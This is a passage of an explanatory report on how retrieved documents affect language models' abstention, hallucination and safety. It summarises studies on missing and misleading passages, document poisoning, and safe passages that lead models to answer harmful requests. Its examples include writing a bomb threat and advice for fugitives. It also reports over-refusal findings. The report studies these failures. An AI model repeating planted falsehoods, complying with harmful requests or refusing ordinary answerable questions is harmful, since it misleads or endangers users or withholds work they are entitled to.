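| Average of all 40 versions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 versions and significantly lowered it in none. Some of this improvement came from models that stopped denying an item's existence and started saying they did not know. If both replies count as declining, models answered 50.5% of the unanswerable questions without documents and 29.8% after one search. This drop of about 21 percentage points was an incidental benefit of documents that contained none of the answers.

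Differences in how often models declined to answer without documents probably explain much of the disagreement with Joren and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question without documents, so adding documents could only lower its rate of declining. Those questions concern facts that change, which is a good reason for a model not to answer from memory. That reason is not apparent in a question about copper horse armour, and most models without documents either guessed or said the armour did not exist. The wiki pages listed every material except copper, which made the omission clear.

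*MuninAI* (2026) also found more abstention, but lower scores. When the software put five retrieved abstracts in the prompt, abstention rose from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. Their scores fell by 21.1 and 17.6 points, respectively, compared with having no documents. If the retriever missed the relevant abstract, the models tended to treat the information as unavailable and didn't try to answer from memory.

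These results don't cover the most capable commercial models, because DeclineCraft's commercial entries are smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Among the 27 models, neither size nor release date was significantly related to correct abstention, so a developer can't assume that a newer or larger model will handle missing answers better.

### Why a visible failure helps

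In DeclineCraft, repeated searching undid part of the benefit and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions, which went from 68.5% to 69.3%. One question was about the Sulfur Cube, a creature too new to appear in the collection. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search. After further searching, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature and described the Magma Cube instead. Some of the decline may have come simply from retrieving more documents. In a comparison of 11 models, retrieving ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%.

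The design of the search tool can affect how likely this mistake is. An ordinary retriever returns its best matches even when they are poor, so a search for information the documents don't contain looks like a partial success. Rewording the query often returns many of the same passages, which gives little sign that the answer is missing.

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative called LogicalRAG. The model writes queries with required words, exact phrases and exclusions, and the search tool returns only passages that meet those conditions. If the model requires a person's name and the word "birthplace" and finds no passages, it can drop a condition and try again. Several failed searches in a row are good evidence that the collection does not contain the fact.

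One test compared LogicalRAG with an agent that used an ordinary retriever but otherwise followed the same procedure. Both used Qwen3.5-Plus and were given 400 questions from each of three datasets, with the passages that supported the answers removed.

| Average over three datasets | Ordinary retriever | LogicalRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Hallucinated | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Correct despite the removal | 10.5% | 9.0% |

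LogicalRAG cut hallucinations by about a third, with improvements in all three datasets. Even the ordinary agent refused more than three quarters of the questions. Most of the 2024 models did much worse with insufficient documents, although they were tested on different questions. The experiment did not test the agents without documents, so it cannot show whether the documents provided incidental protection.

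Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to failed searches being easier to recognise, but they did not isolate that cause. LogicalRAG may also have made the model more willing to give up on any question. On answerable questions, LogicalRAG matched the ordinary retriever in a very large collection (71.7% against 71.6%) but scored lower in smaller ones (78.4% against 80.7%). Their explanation does fit *Search Engines Never Say No*, in which models also declined more often when told explicitly that a search had failed.

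### Deciding when to answer

Joren and colleagues leave the answering model unchanged and add a separate step that decides whether to show its answer. This step uses two signals because neither is reliable enough alone. The first is a yes-or-no label from a smaller model, FLAMe, for whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. The second is the answering model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. For commercial models, the researchers asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and used the higher probability. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct.

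A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, combines the signals. In simplified form:

score = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The method fits the weights a, b and c to past questions with known answers. The system shows the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains. A hospital could set a high threshold and accept many abstentions, while a brainstorming tool could set a low one.

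For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, the combined score improved accuracy on answered questions by 2% to 10% over confidence alone, depending on the dataset and how many questions the system answered. On HotpotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% when it answered around 70% of the questions, and Gemma gained over 10% at its most selective settings. For Gemma on Musique, the sufficiency label received a weight of zero, so it made no difference. The method reduces hallucinations but is far from eliminating them.

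Training the model to abstain worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. In 400 of these, the documents were insufficient and the researchers replaced the answer with "I don't know". On Musique, abstention fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and hallucination rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. In DeclineCraft, models that other researchers had trained to abstain did so too often. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

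A developer can also increase abstention by changing the prompt. When Xie and colleagues told six search agents that abstaining was a valid response, average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 71.4% to 69.9%. However, some models already abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information.

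The bluntest option is to instruct the model to answer only from the documents. Thakur and colleagues tested such a prompt on six open models, with one retrieved passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, largely because the retriever had supplied the right passage for only 46% of the answerable questions. With a prompt that allowed answers from memory, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. Developers should therefore check how often their retriever finds the right passage before using a documents-only instruction.

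## Factual questions with a false document swapped in

A documents-only instruction protects users only if the documents are correct. Suppose the airline's index still contains an old page that gives customers 90 days after a flight to claim a refund, when the current limit is 30. If a customer asks about the deadline, the retriever will return the old page because it is relevant and appears to answer the question. The old page is an example of a misleading document, which is a fluent, relevant document that supports a wrong answer.

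Yohanes Setiawan compared misleading documents with missing ones in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. The study's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, tests a model on the same questions several times, changing only the passages.

### Making a misleading passage

One question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The correct passage names Tami Lynn, born in 1942, and mentions Gert Town in New Orleans. Setiawan's software replaces "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" and leaves the rest unchanged. The altered passage reads as well as the original but supports a wrong answer.

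To find replacements, the software collected names from all the correct passages and sorted them by type, such as people, organisations and countries. It then swapped each answer for another of the same type, of similar length where possible. It shifted years by 10, 20 or 30, for example changing the date of Mount Etna's last eruption from 2017 to 1997, and changed other numbers by 10% to 30%. Finally, it checked that the right answer no longer appeared in the passage.

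Many questions had no clean swap, which left 532 of the original 1,000. Setiawan read 200 of the altered passages and judged 59% fluent, 28% slightly awkward and 13% broken. In one broken passage, Indonesia's opponent was the Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. Leaving out the broken passages made the models' results slightly worse, presumably because absurd swaps are easier to notice.

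### The experiment

Each question comes with five passages in random order. There are four versions.

| Version | Passages | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five answer-bearing passages, with repeats where necessary | Answer |
| Degraded | Three answer-bearing passages and two on-topic ones | Answer |
| Missing | Five on-topic passages without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One altered passage and four on-topic ones without the answer | Abstain |

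Half of the original questions came from Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, and half from HotpotQA, where the answer usually depends on combining two passages. The three models were Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Setiawan used compressed versions that run on a single consumer graphics card and did not train them further. The software forced every reply into a fixed form, with a decision to answer or abstain, the answer itself, a confidence score and a brief reason.

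Setiawan tested five policies for deciding when a model should abstain from answering. The "no cue" prompt contains an instruction to use only the passages and does not mention abstaining. "Explicit abstention" adds an instruction to abstain if the passages do not contain enough information. "Reasoned abstention" has the model work through whether they do, step by step, before deciding. The other two policies use the explicit abstention prompt, then have the model answer the same question from memory, without passages. The "conflict check" compares the two answers, while the "contradiction check" looks for passages that contradict the answer from memory.

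### Missing and misleading evidence

With explicit abstention, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing. A single false passage changed that.

| Model and questions | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 1.0% | 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.0% | 74.3% |
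| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Average | 0.3% | 41.6% |

The misleading version produced more answers in all 30 combinations of model, question set and policy. Under explicit abstention, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name or number, 3% were right, and the rest were wrong in some other way. The models had answered 53.3% to 72.8% of the same questions correctly when given the correct passages and no cue, so they could read the passages well enough.

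Phi-4-mini often declined to answer, even when the passages were good, which makes it look safer than the other two models. Under explicit abstention, it answered only 56.2% of Natural Questions when all five passages were good, compared with about 90% for Llama and Qwen.

The models also abstained more on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact often breaks the chain of reasoning, creating an inconsistency that the model may detect. A HotpotQA question comes with two correct passages, and the misleading version contains an altered copy of one and leaves out the other. A simpler explanation is that a model could abstain because it lacks half the evidence, without detecting anything false. Natural Questions is the cleaner test because it needs only one passage. On that dataset, the three models answered an average of 62.9% of the misleading questions.

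The results for Phi-4-mini also give a rough estimate of incidental protection. Without passages, it declined 66.8% of Natural Questions, so at most 33.2% of its responses were wrong. With one misleading passage among the documents, about 42% were wrong, so the protection was about −9 percentage points or worse. (The two rates may not cover exactly the same questions.) When the passages were on topic but none contained the answer, it answered only 1.0% of the questions, so these passages stopped nearly all of its guesses.

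### Enough evidence and true evidence

The explicit instruction is for the model to check whether the passages contain enough information. The altered passage does, because it names a singer and the question asks for one. It also meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, so a model that judged sufficiency perfectly would still reply "Anne Archer".

This also explains why extra reasoning helped so little, since thinking longer about whether the evidence is sufficient doesn't reveal that it is false. Reasoned abstention lowered the rate of answers to misleading questions only from 41.6% to 37.8%, and it discarded 5.3% of the correct answers the models had given with good passages.

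The other four passages do not mention the right answer, so in most cases a model could detect the swap only by checking the false passage against its own memory. Without documents, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they probably could not have detected most of the swaps. The prompt also told them to use only the provided context, which discourages a model from relying on its memory even when that memory is correct.

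Some researchers would not call the reply a mistake. *HalluLens* (2025) describes FaithEval, a test that gives models passages contradicting common knowledge and fails them if they answer from what they already know instead of from the passages. That standard makes sense for an airline with unusual refund rules, since the model's general idea of airline policy would be wrong. However, an airline with an outdated page needs the opposite behaviour, and a model that sees only the page can't tell which situation it is in.

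### The cost of checking against memory

The conflict check tries to detect falsehood by comparing the model's answer after reading the passages with its answer from memory. If the model abstains after reading the passages, the system abstains. If the model answers, the system checks its answer from memory, ignoring it if the model declined or reported confidence below 50 out of 100. Otherwise, the system compares the wording of the two answers and abstains unless they closely match.

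The contradiction check follows the same steps until the comparison. A separate model then classifies whether each passage contradicts the answer from memory. If any passage does, the system abstains.

| Policy | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, good passages | Correct answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Explicit abstention | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
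| Reasoned abstention | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

(The last column covers questions that each model answered correctly with good passages under explicit abstention.)

Compared with explicit abstention, the conflict check prevents about two thirds of the answers to questions with misleading documents, but the assistant then answers only a third of the questions with good documents. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions, 1,000 of them with misleading documents. Switching to the conflict check would reduce the answers to those 1,000 questions from 416 to 133, and the answers to the other 9,000 from 7,137 to 3,006. The assistant would lose about 15 answers to questions with good documents for each answer prevented on a question with misleading ones.

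Some of the lost answers would have been wrong anyway. Even so, misleading documents would have to affect more than 60% of questions before the check prevented more answers than it lost.

The check often discarded correct answers because the models made confident wrong guesses that conflicted with correct passages. The models' average reported confidence when answering without passages was 91.4, so the cutoff of 50 filtered out almost no guesses. The check also has no effect when a model makes no guess. Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of HotpotQA questions without passages, and the check barely changed its rate of answering questions with misleading passages, from 13.6% to 13.0%.

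The contradiction check keeps more good answers, but it fails when the model's memory and the false passage give the same wrong answer. For Llama on Natural Questions, none of the answers that passed the check on misleading questions was correct.

Setiawan reran this test on Llama with the true answer in place of the model's guess, to find out whether memory or the checking step was causing the system to discard correct answers. When all the passages were good, the share of correct answers discarded fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, so memory had caused most of that loss. The system still answered about 7% of misleading questions. With degraded passages, it still discarded 58.3% of the correct answers, possibly because the checker treated on-topic passages without the answer as contradictions.

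A developer who already had the true answers wouldn't need the check. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools rather than remedies, and suggests looking instead for evidence outside the model, such as agreement between passages or the results of a second, independent search.

### Why the models recognised missing evidence

The near-perfect abstention when evidence was missing is surprising, because much stronger models in Joren and colleagues' tests often gave wrong answers when their documents were insufficient. The most obvious difference is the prompt. Setiawan's explicit policy mentioned the option to abstain, while the prompt in Joren and colleagues' main tests asked for "an accurate and concise answer" without mentioning that option.

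The required response format probably mattered too. Every GRAB-RAG response must begin by choosing between answering and abstaining, and even the no-cue prompt lists both options in its formatting instructions. Under that prompt, the models answered at most 3.6% of the questions with missing evidence in five of the six combinations of model and question set. In the sixth, Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of such questions from Natural Questions.

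Giving a model the option to abstain does not seem to be enough by itself. Joren and colleagues told Mistral 7B to respond "I don't know" if it was uncertain, but even before fine-tuning it abstained on only about a tenth of the questions. However, it could reply with any short phrase and did not have to make a separate decision first.

GRAB-RAG's questions also made missing evidence easier to recognise. They have short factual answers, and Setiawan excluded HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions, which encourage guessing. The software removed every passage containing the answer and chose replacements that did not mention it. In the older study, insufficient documents often contained part of the answer. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

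*IRB* (2026) found that when retrieval failed, leading models often noticed that the passages were irrelevant and declined to answer, and they did not hallucinate more.

### Larger models and more documents

GRAB-RAG's exact figures apply only to small, compressed models given five passages, one of them false. The compression is unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to 74.3%, but larger models recall facts better and might follow the false passage less often.

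Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested current large models with a similar swap. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, altered one statement in a passage to support a wrong answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. They instructed the model either to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they "appear mistaken", or to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows the results on trivia questions from TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the altered statement.

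| Models | Switched, told to trust the documents | Switched, told to prefer its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| Average of seven large models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The large models kept their correct answers more often than the small ones, but they still switched to a false answer about a fifth of the time when told to trust the documents. They had made no errors on these questions without documents, so the false passage caused all of these errors. The prompt did not offer an option to abstain, which some models might have used. The test also excludes questions that a model could not answer from memory, where it would have had less basis for rejecting the false passage.

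In a separate test of 500 questions on two small models, Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that a stricter instruction to trust the documents raised the rate of switching to the false answer by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. It did not clearly increase how often good documents corrected a model's mistakes.

Models can also use false evidence in longer answers. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to combine medical studies into an overall conclusion. When the researchers put misinformation into the documents, every model they tested, including Gemini Flash 2.5 and o4-mini, worked it into a coherent but false conclusion.

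In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), two models abandoned correct answers from memory more often as the proportion of false passages rose. Their stated confidence increased noticeably even when only some of the passages were false.

When a true passage appears alongside a false one, the model can detect the contradiction. On questions with contradictory evidence in *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the conflict and abstained every time, but many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest.

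*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that models are unreliable at detecting flawed documents even when the prompt asks them to look for problems. The study introduced flaws such as contradictions, ambiguities and missing facts, and gave more than 30 models a refusal code for each type. The best model refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time with one document, and the best score with several documents was 47.4%. Neither larger size nor extended reasoning improved performance. These flaws were visible in the question and documents, but a well-made name swap may leave no sign.

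### False pages in live products

Assistants that search the web are exposed to false pages that no one has checked. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a test in which a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true. Attackers can also plant false documents in a collection, which is called poisoning.

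NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that commercial chatbots also repeated more falsehoods as they declined fewer prompts. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots declined 31% of test prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. By then they repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18%. By subtraction, the share of responses that did neither also rose, from 51% to 65%, so search may have turned some refusals into good answers and others into false ones. The chatbots changed in other ways that year, so search may not account for the whole difference. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims in January 2026 repeated them more than 28% of the time.

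Chatbots may still filter out some of the falsehoods that a search engine would show. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the two on false narratives. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the narrative, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page gave only false information. The chatbots failed less often. The two standards are different, but a page of links passes if just one is accurate, so a user who reads only the first result could do worse than the search engine's score suggests.

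## Harmful questions with safe Wikipedia passages added

The tests of missing and misleading passages used harmless questions, and the worst outcome was a wrong answer. In a study carried out at the financial information company Bloomberg and presented at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025, An and colleagues asked questions that a model should decline to answer. Nobody had tampered with the documents and nearly all of them were safe, so a developer would not have expected them to cause harm.

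### How the test worked

The researchers collected 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets and sorted them into 16 categories, including malware, adult content and political campaigning. They assumed that no assistant should answer any of them, with or without documents. They also assumed a user with no special skills who simply asks the questions.

The documents came from the June 2024 English Wikipedia, split into about 20.5 million paragraphs. BM25, a standard word-matching retriever, retrieved the five best matches for each question.

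Each model received every question in three settings: with no documents, with the five passages and an instruction to use only those passages, and with the same passages and permission to use its own knowledge too. Llama Guard 2, a safety judge from Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

The eleven models date from 2023 and 2024. Nine are open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much newer models have replaced all of them, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

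### Results by model

The table shows the rates of harmful answers with no documents and with the documents-only instruction. It separates questions whose five passages were all safe from those with at least one harmful passage.

| Model | No documents | All passages safe | At least one harmful | All questions with passages | Incidental protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% | −0.7 |
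| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% | −8.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% | −8.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% | −2.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% | −6.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% | −9.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% | −13.3 |
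| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% | −16.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% | −0.3 |

(The last two columns are arithmetic from the others and are approximate.)

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given safe Wikipedia passages. Llama-3-8B gave roughly 17 unsafe answers without the passages and more than 500 with them. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers more than tripled, so the problem was not limited to small open models.

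The three exceptions have different explanations. Zephyr's developers started from a Mistral model and removed its safety training, so the documents had little left to weaken. Gemma-7B looked safe because it was bad at using its passages. With passages added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of any model, although its rate rose slightly. In VentureBeat's *Does RAG make LLMs less safe?*, Amanda Stent, Bloomberg's head of AI strategy and research, called the risk "inherent to the way RAG systems are". Claude's result suggests that a model's training can remove most of that risk.

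The models rank broadly the same with and without documents, which fits An and colleagues' conclusion that the safest model without documents will probably also be the safest with them. But the ranking without documents is little help in choosing between models that all look safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B tied at 0.3% unsafe answers without documents, but with passages the two Llama models gave about nine times as many unsafe answers as Claude.

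Unsafe answers also spread to new subjects. Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave them in seven of the 16 categories, most often on practising law without authorisation, malware and personal financial advice. With passages, it gave them in all 16, including misinformation and adult content, where it had been safe. Some of this spread is expected, because the number of unsafe answers rose from 17 to 500 and a larger number will tend to cover more categories. However, the pattern of increases differed between models even though they all received the same passages, so the passages alone can't explain it.

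An and colleagues compared the answers question by question and found that many of the questions that had produced unsafe answers without documents still did so with them. The increase therefore came mostly from additional questions, on top of those a model already answered unsafely.

Harmful-answer rates barely changed when the models were allowed to use their own knowledge as well as the passages. The documents-only instruction gave no noticeable extra protection here, though a developer might expect it to be safer because it forbids the model to add anything from memory.

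### How many of the passages were harmful

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so the models may have been copying it. To check, An and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B label the passages, and counted a passage as harmful only if both labeled it harmful. They counted a set of five passages as harmful if at least one was.

Only 5.3% of the sets were harmful, and most of those were about malware. The other 94.7% contained no harmful answer to the question. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate breaks down as follows:

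harmful-answer rate = (0.947 × 7.9%) + (0.053 × 31.5%) ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

About 82% of the model's unsafe answers therefore came when every passage was safe. Removing all the harmful passages would lower the rate of unsafe answers only to about 8%, assuming the model then answered the affected questions unsafely as often as it did the rest.

Harmful passages raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 7.9% to 31.5%. Part of that increase may come from the questions, because most harmful passages were about malware, which was already one of the model's weakest subjects without documents.

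The two judges could also have missed some harmful passages, since Llama Guard 2 was trained mainly on answers, not documents. However, they would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion. Suppose truly safe passages had no effect, so the model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions with safe sets and 31.5% of questions with harmful ones. About 28% of the sets would then have to be harmful to produce an overall rate of 9.2%, so the judges would have missed four out of every five harmful sets. The researchers also read a sample of the passages and found the labels reliable.

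### From a safe passage to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe passages, and found that the models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. Llama-3-8B, for example, turned a passage about police tracking devices into advice for fugitives. In another case, the passage explained why some people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech promoting denial.

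More puzzlingly, models often added harmful material from memory, although their instructions forbade it and they would not have revealed the same material without documents. The safe passages did not contain this material, so they must have made the models more likely to provide it.

This fits the researchers' conjecture that safety training carries over poorly to summarising. They suggest that once the model starts to answer, it tries to be as helpful as possible and fills the gaps with knowledge from its training. In *Mitigating AI Content Risks in Finance* (2025), Sebastian Gehrmann, Bloomberg's head of responsible AI, also describes a mismatch between training and use. Gehrmann says developers mostly train models on short questions and answers and rarely on finding answers in long texts, especially in safety training.

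The mismatch seems to affect attackers as well, since attack prompts that worked on a model without documents mostly failed once documents were present.

An and colleagues did not test their conjecture, but a later study supports the part about memory. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests together with real web pages. A judge scored each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average score was 1.80 with no page and rose to 2.25 when the models fetched a page that opposed the harmful act, such as a safety warning.

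In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when given no page, but wrote a detailed one after reading a page for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and incident reporting. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in such answers were often absent from the page. When they masked the subject-specific words but kept the page's disapproving tone, the models refused again. This suggests that a page's subject can prompt a model to use what it already knows, even if the page discourages doing so.

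### One passage or several

If documents weaken a model's safety, supplying fewer of them may not be enough to prevent unsafe answers. An and colleagues varied the number of passages and found that a single one could change a model's behaviour considerably. More passages made unsafe answers more likely, even though almost all of the passages were safe. Gehrmann adds that one passage is often enough to turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

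Gehrmann suggested to VentureBeat that developers had not fully considered safety for very long inputs, but length can't fully explain this result because one Wikipedia paragraph is not a long input. Relevance may explain the rest. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, on-topic pages of all kinds raised the average score to 2.66 compared with using no page, while off-topic pages lowered it slightly, to 1.72. A later test on the same harmful questions with different sets of documents also found that unrelated passages made models safer.

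Shortening the prompt would help if length were the cause. If the cause is relevance, the developer has a harder problem, because a retrieved passage has to be relevant to be useful.

### Why Gemma-7B only looked safe

Gemma-7B is the only model in the table with positive incidental protection, but it also did by far the worst on harmless questions. The next table gives the nine open models' results on the 445 questions from Natural Questions whose passages contained the answer. An and colleagues also repeated the test with five random passages in place of the relevant ones.

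| Model | Relevant passages: correct | Relevant passages: declined | Random passages: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.8% | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 63.6% | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 65.4% | 0.7% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 66.3% | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 42.5% | 22.2% | 1.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.6% | 0.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.0% | 0.4% | 21.1% |
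| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

Gemma-7B answered only 42.5% of the questions correctly, more than 20 points below any other model. Despite its refusals, about 35% of its responses were wrong answers, compared with about 34% for Llama-3-8B, so it was mostly refusing questions that other models got right.

Gemma-7B probably declined to answer far more than 22% of the harmful questions when given documents. The 22% refusal rate comes from the harmless test, which used only passages that contained the answer, while most passages in the harmful test did not. A 22% refusal rate would also not be enough on its own to explain why Gemma-7B's unsafe response rate stayed near 3% with documents. Phi-3-Medium and GPT-4o were about as safe as Gemma-7B without documents, but their rates rose to around 13% with them.

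This kind of safety is useless to a developer. The assistant would fail on more than half of ordinary questions, and replacing it with a model that reads documents better could remove the protection along with the fault.

### How closely the models followed their passages

The random passages tested a different ability. They were unrelated to the question, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used its memory despite the instruction. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, Llama-2-70B 21.1%, and Llama-3-8B 0.3%. A low score doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction, since its memory might not contain the answer, but Llama-3-8B would surely have answered more than one in 300 correctly if it had used its memory.

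The model that ignored its documents more often did not show the larger rise in harmful answers, even though such a model may be freer to add harmful material from memory. Llama-2-70B often answered from memory, but its harmful-answer rate rose by less than 3 points, compared with about 9 for Llama-3-8B, which almost never did.

Oddly, Llama-3-8B kept to its documents when they were irrelevant and the question was harmless, but added advice that appeared nowhere in them when they were relevant and the question was harmful, as in the car chase example. An and colleagues did not investigate this contrast. It may be that a relevant passage makes a model more likely to answer and the model then adds what the passage lacks, while an irrelevant passage gives it nothing to build on. If so, a developer can't test a documents-only instruction by asking a few off-topic questions and seeing whether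 the model declines.

### Could the judge have produced the result?

An and colleagues used a single safety judge, Llama Guard 2, to label the answers, and safety judges miss some harmful answers and wrongly flag some harmless ones. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) compared several judges with human labels on 100 answers, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 2's successor, Llama Guard 3, missed 4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. Another widely used judge, from the HarmBench project, missed 12% and wrongly flagged 22%.

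An error rate of 12% is larger than most of the increases in the Bloomberg study, but the errors affect the comparison only if they are more common with documents than without. Llama Guard 2 flagged 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's answers without documents, so it very rarely flagged a plain refusal as harmful. Answers based on documents are likely to be longer and to discuss the subject, so the judge has more opportunities to flag them wrongly.

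Style may add to this. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote the answers in the tone of a formal news report, Llama Guard 3's false alarms rose from 12% to 16%. An increase of two answers out of 50 is weak evidence, but answers drawn from Wikipedia would have a similar tone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also used thousands of human labels to show that judges often overestimate how many answers to attack prompts are harmful.

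Other evidence suggests the judge may have missed harm. In a companion study, Bloomberg staff tried to make financial AI products misbehave and collected 7,340 outputs, which trained annotators labelled. Gehrmann reports that open safety judges, including two versions of Llama Guard, completely failed to identify outputs that broke finance-specific rules. Llama Guard 2 was not one of those judges, but it may well have similar gaps. The Bloomberg questions included personal financial advice, where a general-purpose judge would be least reliable.

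The best evidence that the increase is real is that it also appears with a different judge. Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose scores agreed well with those of human readers on 400 answers. In a version of their experiment with no tool, they pasted each web page directly into the prompt, much as an ordinary RAG system does. The average score across the eight open models rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.47 with one. The percentages in the Bloomberg study may be wrong by several points, but its judge is unlikely to have created the whole effect.

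### Would another retriever or collection change it?

BM25 can match a question to a passage that shares its words but is otherwise unrelated, which is presumably how an account of a Second World War fighter plane ended up in a prompt about escaping the police. Many companies use retrievers that match by meaning instead. She et al. rebuilt the Bloomberg set-up with Contriever, one such retriever, and found that adding documents still changed safety judges' decisions in much the same way. They didn't measure whether the models' own answers became more harmful, so this is only indirect evidence that the Bloomberg findings hold for these retrievers. If relevance drives the effect, a better retriever might make it worse.

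The choice of collection probably matters more. Wikipedia has an article on nearly everything, including car chases, malware and explosives, so a retriever can find relevant passages for almost any harmful question. If a customer asks an airline's assistant how to write malware, the retriever can return only passages from the airline's policy pages, on subjects such as baggage and refunds, and the off-topic results suggest that these would do little harm. The Bloomberg rates therefore probably overstate the danger for an assistant with a narrow and innocent subject. They could understate it for a chemical supplier or a security firm, whose ordinary documents cover topics closer to dangerous ones and may contain more harmful detail than an encyclopedia.

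Stent does not think companies should give up RAG but wants them to add safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *A common hallucination-proofing measure could have unintended consequences*. The companion study complicates that advice for specialised businesses, because a general-purpose filter may miss answers that their own rules forbid.

### Newer commercial models

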